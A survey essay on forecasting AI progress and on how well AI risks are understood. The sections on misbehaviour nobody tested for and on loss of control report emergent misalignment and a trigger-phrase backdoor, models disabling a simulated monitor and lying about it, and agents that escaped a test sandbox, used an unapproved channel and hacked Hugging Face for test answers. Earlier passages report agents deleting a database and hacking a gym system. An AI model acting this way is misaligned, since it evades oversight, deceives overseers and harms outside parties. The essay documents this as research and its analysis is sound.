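A language model first learns by predicting the next token, which is a word or part of a word, in an enormous amount of text. The loss for each token is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct token. The loss is 0.69 if that probability was 50%, and 4.6 if it was 1%. Developers average the loss over many tokens, and a lower average means better predictions.

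The average falls in a regular way as developers add computing power, data and parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). Researchers call this regularity a scaling law. For GPT-4, OpenAI used the formula

$$L(C) = aC^{b} + c$$

where *L* is the loss and *C* is the computing power used in training. OpenAI estimated *a*, *b* and *c* from small models. Because *b* is negative, the first term shrinks as computing power grows, while *c* is the loss that would remain in a model of any size, since no one can predict text perfectly.

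If *c* is 1.0, the first term is also 1.0 for a small model, and each tenfold increase in computing power cuts the first term by 20%, the loss falls from 2.00 to 1.80, 1.64, 1.51 and 1.41. A developer who has trained only the three smallest models can work out the last two losses before training the two largest.

OpenAI (2023) described a forecast of this kind in its *GPT-4 Technical Report*. It fitted the formula to models that had used at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's computing power. It made the forecast shortly after GPT-4's training began, without using any results from that run. GPT-4's final loss, measured on internal OpenAI code that was not in the training data, was very close to the forecast.

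Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues (2022) pointed out in *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* that such forecasts make it less risky to invest in a large model. But the forecasts don't show what the model will be able to do. Suppose that 1 in 100,000 tokens of the text is about making viruses, and that a larger model's loss on those tokens falls by 5, enough to take the model from hopeless to nearly perfect at predicting them. The average loss falls by only 0.00005, which nobody would notice. Ganguli and colleagues compare this to the weather, where the average temperature for a season is easier to predict than the temperature on a given day.

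### Do abilities appear suddenly?

Ganguli and colleagues argued that overall performance is predictable but specific abilities can appear abruptly. One of their examples is three-digit addition. Versions of GPT-3 with fewer than 6 billion parameters got less than 1% of the sums right, the version with 13 billion got 8%, and the one with 175 billion got 80%. They warned that harmful abilities might appear in the same way, in which case testing small models would not reveal them.

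Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) collected dozens of similar cases in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*. They called an ability emergent if small models lack it and large ones have it, so that nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the small models' results.

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that most of the jumps come from how researchers score the answers. In BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests, more than 92% of the supposedly emergent abilities appeared under just two scoring rules, neither of which gives credit for a near miss. When they rescored GPT-3's arithmetic by how far each answer was from the correct one, the improvement became gradual.

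A made-up example shows how this can happen. Suppose a task has 20 steps, and each tenfold increase in computing power halves the chance of getting a step wrong. An answer counts only if every step is right, so the all-or-nothing score is the chance of getting a single step right, raised to the 20th power.

| Computing power | Steps right | Complete answers right |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 0% |
| 10 | 60% | 0.004% |
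| 100 | 80% | 1% |
| 1,000 | 90% | 12% |
| 10,000 | 95% | 36% |
| 100,000 | 97.5% | 60% |

Someone looking at the first three models could have predicted what came next from the middle column, but from the last column alone would probably have concluded that this kind of AI could not do the task.

Schaeffer and colleagues seem to be right about many of the published jumps, but that does not settle whether people can foresee harmful abilities. Some harms are all-or-nothing. A cyberattack with 20 necessary steps fails if any step fails, so for an attacker who relies entirely on the AI, the last column is the relevant one, and the jump in it is real. A small error in predicting accuracy on each step also becomes a large error in predicting complete answers. A forecaster who expects 90% of steps to be right when the true figure is 95% will predict that 12% of 20-step answers are completely right,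 instead of 36%.

The all-or-nothing score can also hide a danger that already exists. If the mistakes of the model that gets 80% of the steps right are independent, it scores 1%, but a hacker who can fix up to three wrong steps could use 41% of its answers.

The bigger difficulty is that someone has to think of a test before anyone can plot its results. Ganguli and colleagues noted that people may not discover what a model can do until someone happens to ask. The makers of AI Dungeon, a fantasy role-playing game, had adapted GPT-3 to tell stories, but players found that the right inputs could get it to discuss any topic, which a scaling law for storytelling would not have revealed.

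Forecasting has improved for abilities that have tests. OpenAI predicted how many problems GPT-4 would solve on part of a programming test by extrapolating from models with at most a thousandth of its computing power. But it also reported that extrapolation failed on a test called Hindsight Neglect, where larger models had been doing worse than smaller ones until GPT-4 reversed the trend.

Researchers have often predicted test scores in two stages, using computing power to predict loss (or a similar measure) and then using that to predict the score. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025) proposed a formula that predicts the score directly from computing power. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) trained a neural network to predict how scores would continue, rather than looking for one formula, because some scores rise steadily with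 scale, others level off and some get worse. Across 66 tasks, the network's predictions of accuracy were off by 1.99 percentage points on average, compared with 3.56 for a standard S-shaped curve.

An average error of 2 points is small, but the error could still be large on one task, and that task might be the dangerous one. The network also needs a model's earlier scores on a task to predict later ones. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* used openly available models, and it is unclear how well the method would work for a company's newest system. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) states that scaling laws for test scores have been much noisier and less reliable than those for loss. It also cites evidence that scores can look more predictable than they are when developers train their models on the kind of task being tested.

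### What forecasters expected

A scaling law assumes that developers keep doing much the same thing on a larger scale. Human forecasters can also allow for new methods and more money, though so far they have usually allowed too little. In August 2021 the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt started a contest in which paid forecasters predicted the best scores AI would reach on four tests by the end of June 2022. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* analysed a later survey, in which 421 people predicted scores at the end of 2025. The table shows the contest's four tests and four of the survey's five.

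| Date | Test | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2022 | MATH (competition problems) | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| June 2022 | MMLU (exams in many subjects) | 57.1% | 67.5% |
| June 2022 | Something Something v2 (recognising actions in videos) | 73.0% | 75.3% |
| June 2022 | CIFAR-10 (recognising images that someone has altered to fool the AI) | 70.4% | 66.6% |
| End of 2025 | FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 40% | 40.7% |
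| End of 2025 | OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 60% | 72.6% |
| End of 2025 | Cybench (hacking competitions) | 62% | 82% |
| End of 2025 | SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 88% | 80.9% |

The 2022 results on the MATH and MMLU benchmarks fell outside the ranges that the forecasters had considered 90% likely. They had not expected AI to pass 50% on MATH until 2025. Most of the jump came from Google's Minerva model, which raised the best score from about 7% to 50%. The prizes were small and the contest's website limited how much uncertainty people could express, but forecasters who did not face these problems also expected much slower progress than occurred.

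Some forecasts did better the following year. Steinhardt (2023), in *AI forecasting two years in*, compared several forecasts for June 2023, including one Steinhardt published in advance. The actual MATH score of 69.6% was slightly below the middle of Steinhardt's range, and the MMLU score was somewhat above it. The forecasting website Metaculus did about as well. But the forecasters from Steinhardt's original contest again made predictions that were far too low on MMLU.

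The specialists and superforecasters in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament also underestimated AI progress. The table gives the probabilities they assigned in 2022 to four results that later occurred, according to the Forecasting Research Institute.

| Result | Specialists | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
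| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

When good forecasters give events a 9% chance, they should expect some of them to happen, but not nearly all. However, the same general advance in language models raised the scores on all four questions, so the questions were not independent tests. Anyone who underestimated that advance would have been wrong on all four.

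The 2025 survey looks better, partly because its forecasters had more recent trends to extend and only a year to predict. They were also unusually inclined to expect fast progress. Half thought that by 2030 machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people. Even so, they underestimated hacking scores by 20 points. Epoch AI read their written reasons and found that some had not extended the existing trend, and that many thought companies would be reluctant to publish high hacking scores.

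The same forecasters did worse on questions about dangers and real-world effects. They expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have combined annualised revenue of $16 billion, but the actual figure was $30.4 billion. They gave a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks from medium to high during the year, which it did. An event with a 30% chance is not very surprising when it happens, but the forecasters' reasons suggest a specific mistake, because many doubted that a model could meaningfully help people with little training to develop such weapons. Forecasters can therefore predict test scores correctly and still misjudge when a model becomes dangerous.

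### Mathematics and the forecasts of 2026

Forecasts made in 2026 have gone out of date within months. The evaluation organisation METR measures an AI system's "time horizon", the length of software task, in human expert hours, that the system completes about half the time. In the Planned Obsolescence blog post *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (2026), a METR researcher revisits a forecast from January, when the best system had a time horizon of about five hours. The long-run trend implied somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of the year, and the researcher forecast 24. In February a new model reached about 12 hours, and the researcher raised the end-of-year guess to more than 100.

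METR's measurement has become less precise as AI has improved, because it has few tasks long enough to challenge the newest systems. The 95% confidence interval for its 12-hour estimate ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. Forecasters' best trend line can therefore become unreliable just as progress speeds up.

Progress in mathematics was a larger surprise. In September 2026 OpenAI released a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow and one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems. On 20 November the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge announced that he and Anthropic's model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers. The proof consists of 17 million lines of code that a computer can check, and independent mathematicians confirmed it with several checking programs (Williams 2026, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s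 most famous problem*).

Almost nobody forecast that the Riemann Hypothesis would be proved in 2026. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that Metaculus users expected a proof around 2035 just before the announcement, and in the 2040s as recently as July. Some of those forecasts were probably out of date, so well-informed users may have expected a proof before 2035, but nowhere near as early as 2026. Asked for the chance of a proof within 40 days, Claude put it at 0.05%. The median answer to a broader Metaculus question, *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem* (2024), was December 2035 in one snapshot. Only 17 people had answered, and the question requires the AI to work independently and a journal to publish the proof, which is a stricter test than the discovery of a proof.

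Mathematicians were surprised too. Daniel Litt, for example, bet in 2025 against AI writing a paper worthy of a leading journal, and had conceded by August 2026, according to Be Giant's *Why this prof bet against AI’s math skills*.

These results have led some people to revise much larger forecasts. Early in the year, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel thought superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) now expects AI to match the best human experts in every field by 2030. He mainly argues that AI research, like proving theorems, rewards persistence on well-defined problems whose solutions people can check. The philosopher Toby Ord objects that there is very little evidence yet of AI asking powerful questions or finding new fields of mathematics. Patel replies that AI companies can make progress without new theory,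 because they mostly need to find out which methods work.

The advance in mathematics is good evidence that earlier forecasts underestimated how fast AI would improve on problems with checkable answers, but it is weaker evidence about progress elsewhere. Well-informed people still disagree. In Patel's *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), the researcher Ege Erdil gives about a 20% chance that AI will improve fast enough to surpass every human expert before 2029. The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo puts the chance above 50%.

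### Progress that came late

In the tests above, forecasters also overestimated how well AI would fix software and recognise altered images. The shortfall on altered images matters for safety because AI systems were still easier to fool than forecasters had expected, while their abilities grew faster than expected.

Company leaders and famous researchers have made bolder predictions. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) tracks 11 prominent public forecasts, and by September 2026 it had marked four of the five settled ones as wrong. Those four include Geoffrey Hinton's forecast that AI would make radiologists obsolete and Elon Musk's that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025. The site deliberately tracks the most publicised predictions, which are likely to be extreme, so the 20% success rate is weak evidence about forecasts in general.

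Todd (2026), in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, looked at predictions from a wider range of people over 18 months. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, and AI experts also underestimated it. Company leaders were mostly slightly too optimistic. Todd suggests that what they promised within six months tended to arrive in six to 18 months.

Whether a forecast is too low or too high also depends on the kind of task. In January 2026 the METR researcher made ten predictions for the year, and scored them in August in Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026). AI had already solved every problem at that year's International Mathematical Olympiad. But it was unclear whether any AI agent had organised a children's birthday party from start to finish. The researcher had given this an 80% chance of happening by the end of the year. No agent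 was close to organising a wedding for 100 guests.

Forecasters may also underestimate hazardous capabilities most when success is easy to check. A hacker's program either breaks into a computer or doesn't, so developers can train AI on hacking much as they train it on mathematics. In 2025, forecasters underestimated AI's results on hacking more than on any other test they forecast. Success is harder to check in a crime that depends on finding suppliers, paying accomplices and keeping everyone's story consistent for months, so it is harder to train AI for. Forecasts for that kind of hazard may have been more accurate, but there are too few results to be sure.

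### Forecasting rare behaviour

A developer can know what a model is able to do without knowing how often it will do it. A chatbot that can explain how to make a poison may refuse nearly every time. The exceptions matter because a company might test a model on 1,000 questions and then release it to people who ask billions. If each of a million questions has a one-in-a-million chance of getting a dangerous answer, the chance of at least one dangerous answer is 63%.

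Ordinary testing is not much help in estimating very small probabilities. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024) points out that when an output's probability is much smaller than one divided by the number of samples, the tester will almost always count zero occurrences. From that count, the tester cannot tell a probability of one in 10 billion from one that is 10 billion times smaller.

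In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) calculate the probability that a model will give a harmful answer to each question, even if it has never given one in testing. They call this the elicitation probability. When the harmful answer is a particular sentence, they can calculate this directly from the probabilities the model assigns to each token, without waiting for the model to produce the sentence.

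Most of the danger comes from the few questions with the highest probabilities. Jones and colleagues use a result from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that engineers use to estimate the height of a once-in-a-century flood from a few decades of records. They convert each elicitation probability *p* into a score:

$$\psi = -\ln(-\ln p)$$

Among the most dangerous questions, the expected highest score should rise linearly with the logarithm of the number of questions. Jones and colleagues fit a line to the ten highest scores in the test and extend it to larger numbers of questions.

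Suppose, using invented figures, that the worst question in a typical set of 100 has a one-in-a-million (10<sup>-6</sup>) chance of producing the harmful answer, and the worst in a set of 1,000 has a 1-in-10,000 (10<sup>-4</sup>) chance. The exponent shrinks by a third, from 6 to 4. If the scores follow a straight line, each further tenfold increase in the number of questions shrinks the exponent by a third of its current size.

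| Number of questions | Exponent | Chance of a harmful answer to the worst question |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 6 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 1,000 | 4 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10,000 | 2.67 | 1 in 460 |
| 100,000 | 1.78 | 1 in 60 |
| 1,000,000 | 1.19 | 1 in 15 |

A company that tested 1,000 questions would probably have seen no harmful answers. According to the forecast, a million questions are likely to include one that draws a harmful answer about once in every 15 attempts, and someone who finds it can ask it again.

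To check the method, the researchers had an AI model write 100,000 questions for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, asking for instructions to make it. They then used results from small sets of questions to forecast results for large ones, using several Claude models. When they used 900 questions to predict the worst result from 90,000, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the actual result 86% of the time. Across all the combinations they tried, it was within a factor of ten 72% of the time. The forecast was too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the questions instead of just the worst ones. Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates because they falsely reassure developers.

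They also tested for misaligned actions, such as seeking power or avoiding being switched off. They varied the system prompt, the standing instructions that a business gives to a model, and asked the model to choose between two actions. Their forecasts of how likely the worst prompt was to produce a misaligned choice were off by 5 percentage points on average. However, choosing an action in a test is very different from carrying it out, and Jones and colleagues acknowledge that a model may behave differently when it has more freedom.

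The method's main limitation is that it assumes people will ask the same kinds of question after release as in the test. Criminals change their questions when the first ones fail, and ordinary users find new uses for a model. The experiments also covered at most a thousandfold increase in the number of questions, while going from 1,000 test questions to a billion real ones is a millionfold increase. The straight line may continue that far, but nobody has checked. Jones and colleagues suggest applying the method to real use after release, so developers can update the forecast as people's questions change.

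Later research has addressed individual parts of the problem. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) estimates the probability of one specified rare event by searching among a model's activations, the numbers it computes internally. These estimates could replace some of the resource-intensive measurements that Jones's method needs.

Developers cannot learn from a probability alone what the bad answers will look like, which they need to know to prevent them. *PosteriorBench* (November 2026) tests methods for producing realistic examples of a rare behaviour in roughly their natural proportions. It started with very simple behaviours, such as swearing or switching language, which a program can detect from the text alone. Even for these, no method was both efficient and faithful to the model's real behaviour. None of the earlier training methods outperformed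 the obvious approach of sampling until enough true examples turn up and then training a copy of the model on them. That approach is least practical for the rarest behaviours, where finding even one example may take millions of attempts.

### Misbehaviour nobody thought to test for

All these methods require someone to name the behaviour first. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) described a behaviour that few people would have named. They took GPT-4o, then one of OpenAI's main models, and trained it further on 6,000 examples in which an assistant writes code with security holes and doesn't tell the user. When they asked it questions unrelated to code, it sometimes wrote that AI should enslave humans or gave dangerous advice. On a selected set of these questions, it gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time, while the original GPT-4o never did.

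Training on insecure code did not make the model broadly misaligned when the user in the training examples asked for the code for a computer security class. In another version of the experiment, the researchers trained the model to write insecure code only when a particular phrase appeared in the request. It then gave misaligned answers only when the phrase was present, so a tester who didn't know the phrase would have found nothing wrong.

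Experts had apparently not expected these results. Before publication, the team showed AI safety researchers a long list of possible experimental results, with the real ones mixed in, and asked how surprising each would be. Owain Evans, a team member, reported that the researchers found the real results highly surprising. Asking beforehand gives better evidence than asking afterwards, when many people will feel that they had expected the results. But the survey measured surprise, not probability, so it can't show whether the experts would have given the results a 1% or a 20% chance.

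Within months, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI published an explanation in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025). They found a pattern in the model's activations that was linked to toxic characters in its original training text. The pattern became stronger in the misaligned models, and they could use it to predict which models would misbehave. Further training on a few hundred harmless examples largely removed the misalignment. Developers can now look for this pattern before they release a model, but they could not have known to look for it before Betley and colleagues ran their experiment.

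## Which AI risks are well understood?

Researchers understand AI-assisted fraud, hacking and bias fairly well. They know much less about loss of control, biological weapons and gradual changes in how people think. But a risk can be well understood in one respect and not in another, so it helps to ask four questions about each:

- Do researchers know the mechanism, meaning the steps by which AI leads to the harm?
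- Has the harm happened outside the laboratory?
- Has anyone measured how often it happens?
- Can anyone put a limit on the worst case?

Researchers can usually establish whether a harm can happen, and how often it does, more easily than how bad it could get. One well-documented case is enough to show that a harm can happen. Showing how often it happens takes a survey or complete records, and nobody can observe a worst case in advance.

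### Three international reports

Bengio, Clare and colleagues published the second *International AI Safety Report* in February 2026, with guidance from more than 100 experts. They reviewed the evidence on eight risks from general-purpose AI and listed what evidence was missing for each. They covered only risks that arise at the frontier of AI's capabilities, so they left out bias and privacy, which the 2025 edition had covered. They used only evidence published before December 2025, and some of their conclusions went out of date within months.

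Two later reports cover more topics. In July, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026), a group of 40 experts set up by the United Nations, published a preliminary assessment that also deals with human rights, children and the environment. In November, Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2026) reported on AI risks in *Frontier AI Safety and Governance*, written for the World Internet Conference, an international organisation based in Beijing.

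Qiao and colleagues sort risks into five areas and compare tests of AI models, records of incidents and the opinions of experts. They find real harm in three areas: crime and other misuse, false information, and failures in critical systems such as hospitals and banks. They expect harm to build up slowly in the fourth, which covers employment, education and people's judgement. They write that the triggers of the fifth, catastrophic risk, remain "insufficiently understood".

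The three reports mostly agree, but they are not independent. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chaired the first and co-chairs the UN panel, and both later reports cite the first one. The agreement among the three shows that people from many countries and institutions accept the same evidence, but it does less to show that the evidence is sound.

### Fraud and fake images

Criminals use AI to clone voices, write convincing messages and make sexual images of real people. The mechanism is simple. AI makes good fakes cheap to produce, and most people cannot recognise them. In one study described by Bengio and colleagues, listeners mistook cloned voices for the real speaker 80% of the time. There are also many real cases, including some in which company executives sent millions to fraudsters.

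How often this happens is much less clear. Most of the evidence comes from databases of individual incidents, and victims often don't report them because they are embarrassed or afraid of further harm. One of the better measurements is a survey of more than 16,000 people in ten countries, in which 2.2% said that someone had used AI to make intimate images of them without their consent. The figure excludes people who never found out, and it doesn't show how many cases occur each year.

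More recent figures are larger but no easier to interpret. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI cites an estimate that 1.2 million children in 11 countries have had their pictures turned into sexual deepfakes. According to Qiao and colleagues, the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) recorded about 2,700 AI incidents and hazards of all kinds in 2024, about 4,600 in 2025 and more than 4,600 in the first eight months of 2026. Qiao and colleagues warn against treating this increase as growth in harm. The OECD collects the records automatically from news reports, so part of the increase may come from journalists writing more about AI.

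Reported losses from AI-assisted crime in 2025 cannot exceed the FBI's total of nearly $21 billion for all reported cyber-enabled crime that year. This upper limit is very loose and excludes unreported losses. AI-assisted fraud is therefore well documented, but its prevalence is poorly measured. A bank can warn its customers about cloned voices, for example, but it can't say how many of them will receive such a call next year.

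### Manipulation

Evidence that AI can change people's minds comes mainly from experiments, some of them large. In one with nearly 77,000 participants, conversations with AI systems moved people's views on policy by 12 percentage points. In another, people changed their answers to trivia questions by 17 points after talking to an AI system and by 9 after talking to a person.

Outside the laboratory, the effects seem smaller. Bengio and colleagues report that AI companies investigated influence campaigns that used their products and found little sign that people had shared the content widely. Only about 1% of the content flagged as misleading on social media was classed as AI-generated. Participants in an experiment are certain to read the message, whereas a propagandist first has to reach people. Voters also hear from the other side, and may think harder about a real election than about a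 researcher's question.

By July there was more evidence of what AI can do, but not much more of its actual effects. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI reports that additional training made models up to 51% more persuasive, and that their false claims were as persuasive as their true ones. It also states that deepfakes have heavily influenced elections, but in its own case study it is more cautious and acknowledges that experts disagree about AI's role in such cases. Before Ireland's 2025 presidential election, for example, a deepfake video falsely announced that the candidate Catherine Connolly had withdrawn. The platform removed it after complaints, and Connolly won.

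To measure how AI-generated fakes affect an election, researchers would have to compare people who saw them with similar people who did not. Social media companies have much of the data needed for this, but outside researchers usually do not.

### Cyberattacks

AI-assisted hacking changed more during 2026 than any other risk on the list. In February, Bengio and colleagues cited strong evidence that criminals and state-backed groups used AI for hacking. One AI company reported that attackers had automated 80–90% of the work of a break-in. At that time, nobody had reported an attack that AI carried out from start to finish. The main uncertainty was whether AI was causing more attacks, because a rise in recorded attacks could also come from better detection or something else.

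In the spring, AI models became much better at finding flaws in software. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI reports that one model found a 27-year-old flaw in an operating system known for its security. With the help of such models, the makers of the Firefox browser fixed 423 security bugs in April 2026, up from 20 to 30 a month in 2025. The fixes made Firefox users safer, but an attacker with the same models could have found the same bugs.

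Attacks increased in the autumn. *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (CyberScoop, November 2026) reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre had seen "a marked rise" since September. Japan's privacy regulator received 830 reports of breaches by unauthorised access in the first 16 days of October, compared with fewer than 200 a month in the spring, according to *Double Trouble* (Nippon.com, November 2026). At that pace, the October total would be about 1,600, at least eight times the monthly level in the spring.

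Better detection is unlikely to explain such a large increase in half a year, but a flaw in one widely used program might explain part of it. The Japanese figure also covers all unauthorised access. Investigators think AI played a part in many of these breaches, but nobody has measured its share.

The British agency also said that the attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent than earlier ones but not new in kind, and that good security practice would have prevented nearly all of them. The mechanism is therefore well understood, but the worst case is not, because it depends on how many organisations run the same vulnerable software and whether defenders repair it before attackers get in. Qiao and colleagues note that, in tests, frontier models still could not complete a whole attack on a well-defended target by themselves, though this offers little reassurance for poorly defended targets,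 such as a hospital with old computers.

### Biological and chemical weapons

AI systems can provide a lot of information that would be useful to someone making a biological weapon. In one study, OpenAI's o3 model did better than 94% of experts at troubleshooting virology experiments. But a knowledge test doesn't show that a beginner with a chatbot could make a weapon, which would also require equipment, restricted materials and practical skill.

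A more direct test is an "uplift study", in which one group gets an AI system, another gets only the internet, and researchers compare their performance. Bengio and colleagues describe mixed results. Earlier studies found little or no effect, though they were small and used older models. A more recent one found that AI without safeguards helped substantially. Its participants worked on stand-in tasks, because letting people try to obtain a real weapon would be dangerous and probably illegal.

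Several companies added safeguards to their new models in 2025 because they could not rule out that the models would help a beginner develop such weapons. The safeguards are therefore not proof that the models were dangerous. In July, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI concluded that AI is lowering the expertise needed for these weapons, but it listed the size of the risk among the questions that scientists cannot yet answer with confidence.

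Public research may never close part of this gap, because governments classify some of the relevant data and researchers withhold results that might help an attacker. Even if a few officials understand the risk well, everyone else may still have to rely on their assessment.

### Unreliable systems

Researchers broadly understand why AI systems make things up, but they cannot predict which answers will be wrong. A language model learns many ways to change a sentence while keeping it fluent, but far fewer of them also keep it true. For example, if you change the name in a true sentence about a person, the result reads just as well but is probably false.

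The harm from AI errors is well documented. Lawyers have cited cases that do not exist, and patients have received wrong diagnoses. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI reports that machine translation into Tigrinya, a language of Eritrea and Ethiopia, has turned "smallpox" into "syphilis" and "antibiotics" into "insecticides".

Researchers can measure error rates in tests, but not how often the errors hurt people. In one study, models gave potentially harmful answers to 19% of medical questions. To estimate the number of injuries, an assessor would also need to know how many people ask such questions and how many act on the answers.

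Less is known about AI agents, which carry out tasks instead of only answering questions. Bengio and colleagues found that tests of agents' reliability were few and lacked common standards. Some evidence comes from individual incidents. In July 2025, an agent deleted a company's live database after the user had asked it to pause changes to the code. A newsletter from the Center for AI Safety, an American research organisation, mentions a 2026 case in which an agent hacked a gym's administrative system and interfered with the waiting list after a man asked it to book him into a class. These cases show what can go wrong, but nobody knows how often such failures happen.

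The worst case depends on what the system controls and how many organisations use it. Qiao and colleagues cite a warning from the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system, that banks rely on a small number of AI suppliers. A single supplier's failure could disrupt many banks at once.

### Loss of control after July 2026

Bengio and colleagues define loss of control as a situation in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining it would be extremely costly or impossible. This would require systems with the ability to undermine human control, a tendency to use that ability, and an environment that gave them the opportunity. In February, the evidence for the first two came mostly from laboratories. For instance, models that researchers had told to pursue a goal "at all costs" switched off a simulated monitoring system and then made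 false statements about it. Such attempts usually failed in basic ways or were noticed.

In July, OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could hack, in an environment that was supposed to be cut off from the internet. The agents escaped it, shared information through an unapproved channel, and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. They were looking for answers to the test. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) calls this a "warning shot" and describes "dangerous actions that no human directed". OpenAI let three outside researchers investigate at its offices for a total of six days, and they published their own account, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026).

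The incident changed the evidence on loss of control. Over several days, the agents defeated real safeguards, rather than a simulated monitor, and harmed an outside company. Some experts had argued that loss of control was implausible because monitoring would catch dangerous behaviour and stop it, but OpenAI's own monitoring raised the alarm only after the damage was done, three days after Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July.

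OpenAI attributes the incident to a combination of familiar problems, such as models cheating to get a higher score and refusing to give up on tasks that seemed impossible. The agents did not need a plan to take power for this to happen. According to the Center for AI Safety, records of the agents' reasoning suggest that some recognised they were going beyond the test and carried on anyway.

Finally, it led other companies to look for similar incidents. Anthropic searched its records and found that its models had also reached the internet and hacked into companies during tests, and Meta then found the same. These cases provide different evidence. Qiao and colleagues point out that Anthropic had set up its test environments incorrectly, so its models, unlike OpenAI's, had not broken out of a working enclosure.

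OpenAI stopped the agents and repaired its systems, so this was not a full loss of control. We can learn little from the incident about how often an ordinary AI assistant would do something similar, because the models were running with reduced safeguards on a test that asked them to hack. The incident also doesn't help put an upper limit on how bad the worst case could be. It is strong evidence that AI systems can get past the controls around them without anyone telling them to, but much weaker evidence that they could keep people from regaining control.

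### Jobs

Economists know how AI could reduce or increase employment. If AI lets a translator do twice as much work, a company may need half as many translators, or it may charge less and attract enough new customers to keep them all. The outcome depends on demand and can differ between occupations.

The evidence so far suggests that AI affects the employment of young workers most. Bengio and colleagues describe national studies from the United States and Denmark that found no effect on total employment. Other studies found falling employment among early-career workers in the occupations most exposed to AI, while older workers in the same occupations kept their jobs. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI puts the relative fall at roughly 15% for exposed American workers aged 22 to 25.

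A Bank of Korea study from August 2026 found a similar pattern. Over four years, the number of employed South Koreans aged 15 to 29 fell by 285,000, and 268,000 of those losses were in industries highly exposed to AI. Employment of people in their fifties rose in the same industries. This fits the idea that AI does the work companies used to give to beginners, but an ageing population could produce similar figures. The bank could not separate AI's effect from other causes, such as changes in how companies hire.

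The main gap is in government statistics on who uses AI for what, which are poor even though employment statistics are good. Most studies therefore rely on "exposure", an estimate of how many of a job's tasks AI could do. A job can be highly exposed even if nobody in it uses AI. Companies also have a reason to blame AI for layoffs they would have made anyway, since it sounds better than admitting that sales are down.

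The worst case has no agreed limit. The panel cites forecasts that range from a productivity gain of less than 1% over ten years to a scenario in which output rises tenfold, wages fall sharply and almost all income goes to the owners of capital.

### Skills, judgement and dependence

People who rely on AI may lose the ability to work without it. Bengio and colleagues cite a study in which doctors who had used AI for three months became about 6% worse at finding tumours without it. The strongest evidence comes from an experiment with nearly 1,000 secondary school students in Turkey, because the researchers controlled who received AI. Students with an ordinary chatbot did 48% better on practice problems than students who never had AI, but scored about 17% lower than them in an exam where neither group could use it. A version of the chatbot that gave hints instead of answers improved practice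 results by 127% and reduced the harm, which suggests that the damage depends on how companies design their products.

The evidence on mental health is harder to judge. OpenAI estimated that about 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users show signs of a crisis such as psychosis or mania, which was about 490,000 people when the estimate appeared. The estimate does not show that ChatGPT made anyone ill, because some people in any group of 700 million will be in crisis, and nobody has published a suitable comparison with people who do not use chatbots.

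The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI links chatbots that flatter and agree with their users to "documented deaths", while Bengio and colleagues found no clear evidence that chatbots cause any particular mental health problem. Both statements can be true. People have died after long conversations in which a chatbot responded badly, but much of the argument that the chatbot caused their deaths relies on lawsuits, and a few cases cannot show how often chatbots cause deaths.

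Researchers do not agree on how to measure autonomy, the capacity to make one's own choices and act on them. They also lack long-term studies and access to people's real conversations with chatbots. Children who started using chatbots in 2023 have not yet grown up, so any effects on them as adults cannot yet be observed.

### Bias and privacy

Bias and privacy problems have been documented for longer than most of the risks above, because they arose with older and simpler AI systems. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*, studied a program that American hospitals used to choose patients for extra care. The program predicted each patient's future costs, assuming that sicker patients cost more. But less money was spent on Black patients than on equally sick white patients, so the program underestimated how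 ill Black patients were. Correcting this would have raised the proportion of Black patients among those chosen for extra care from 17.7% to 46.5%.

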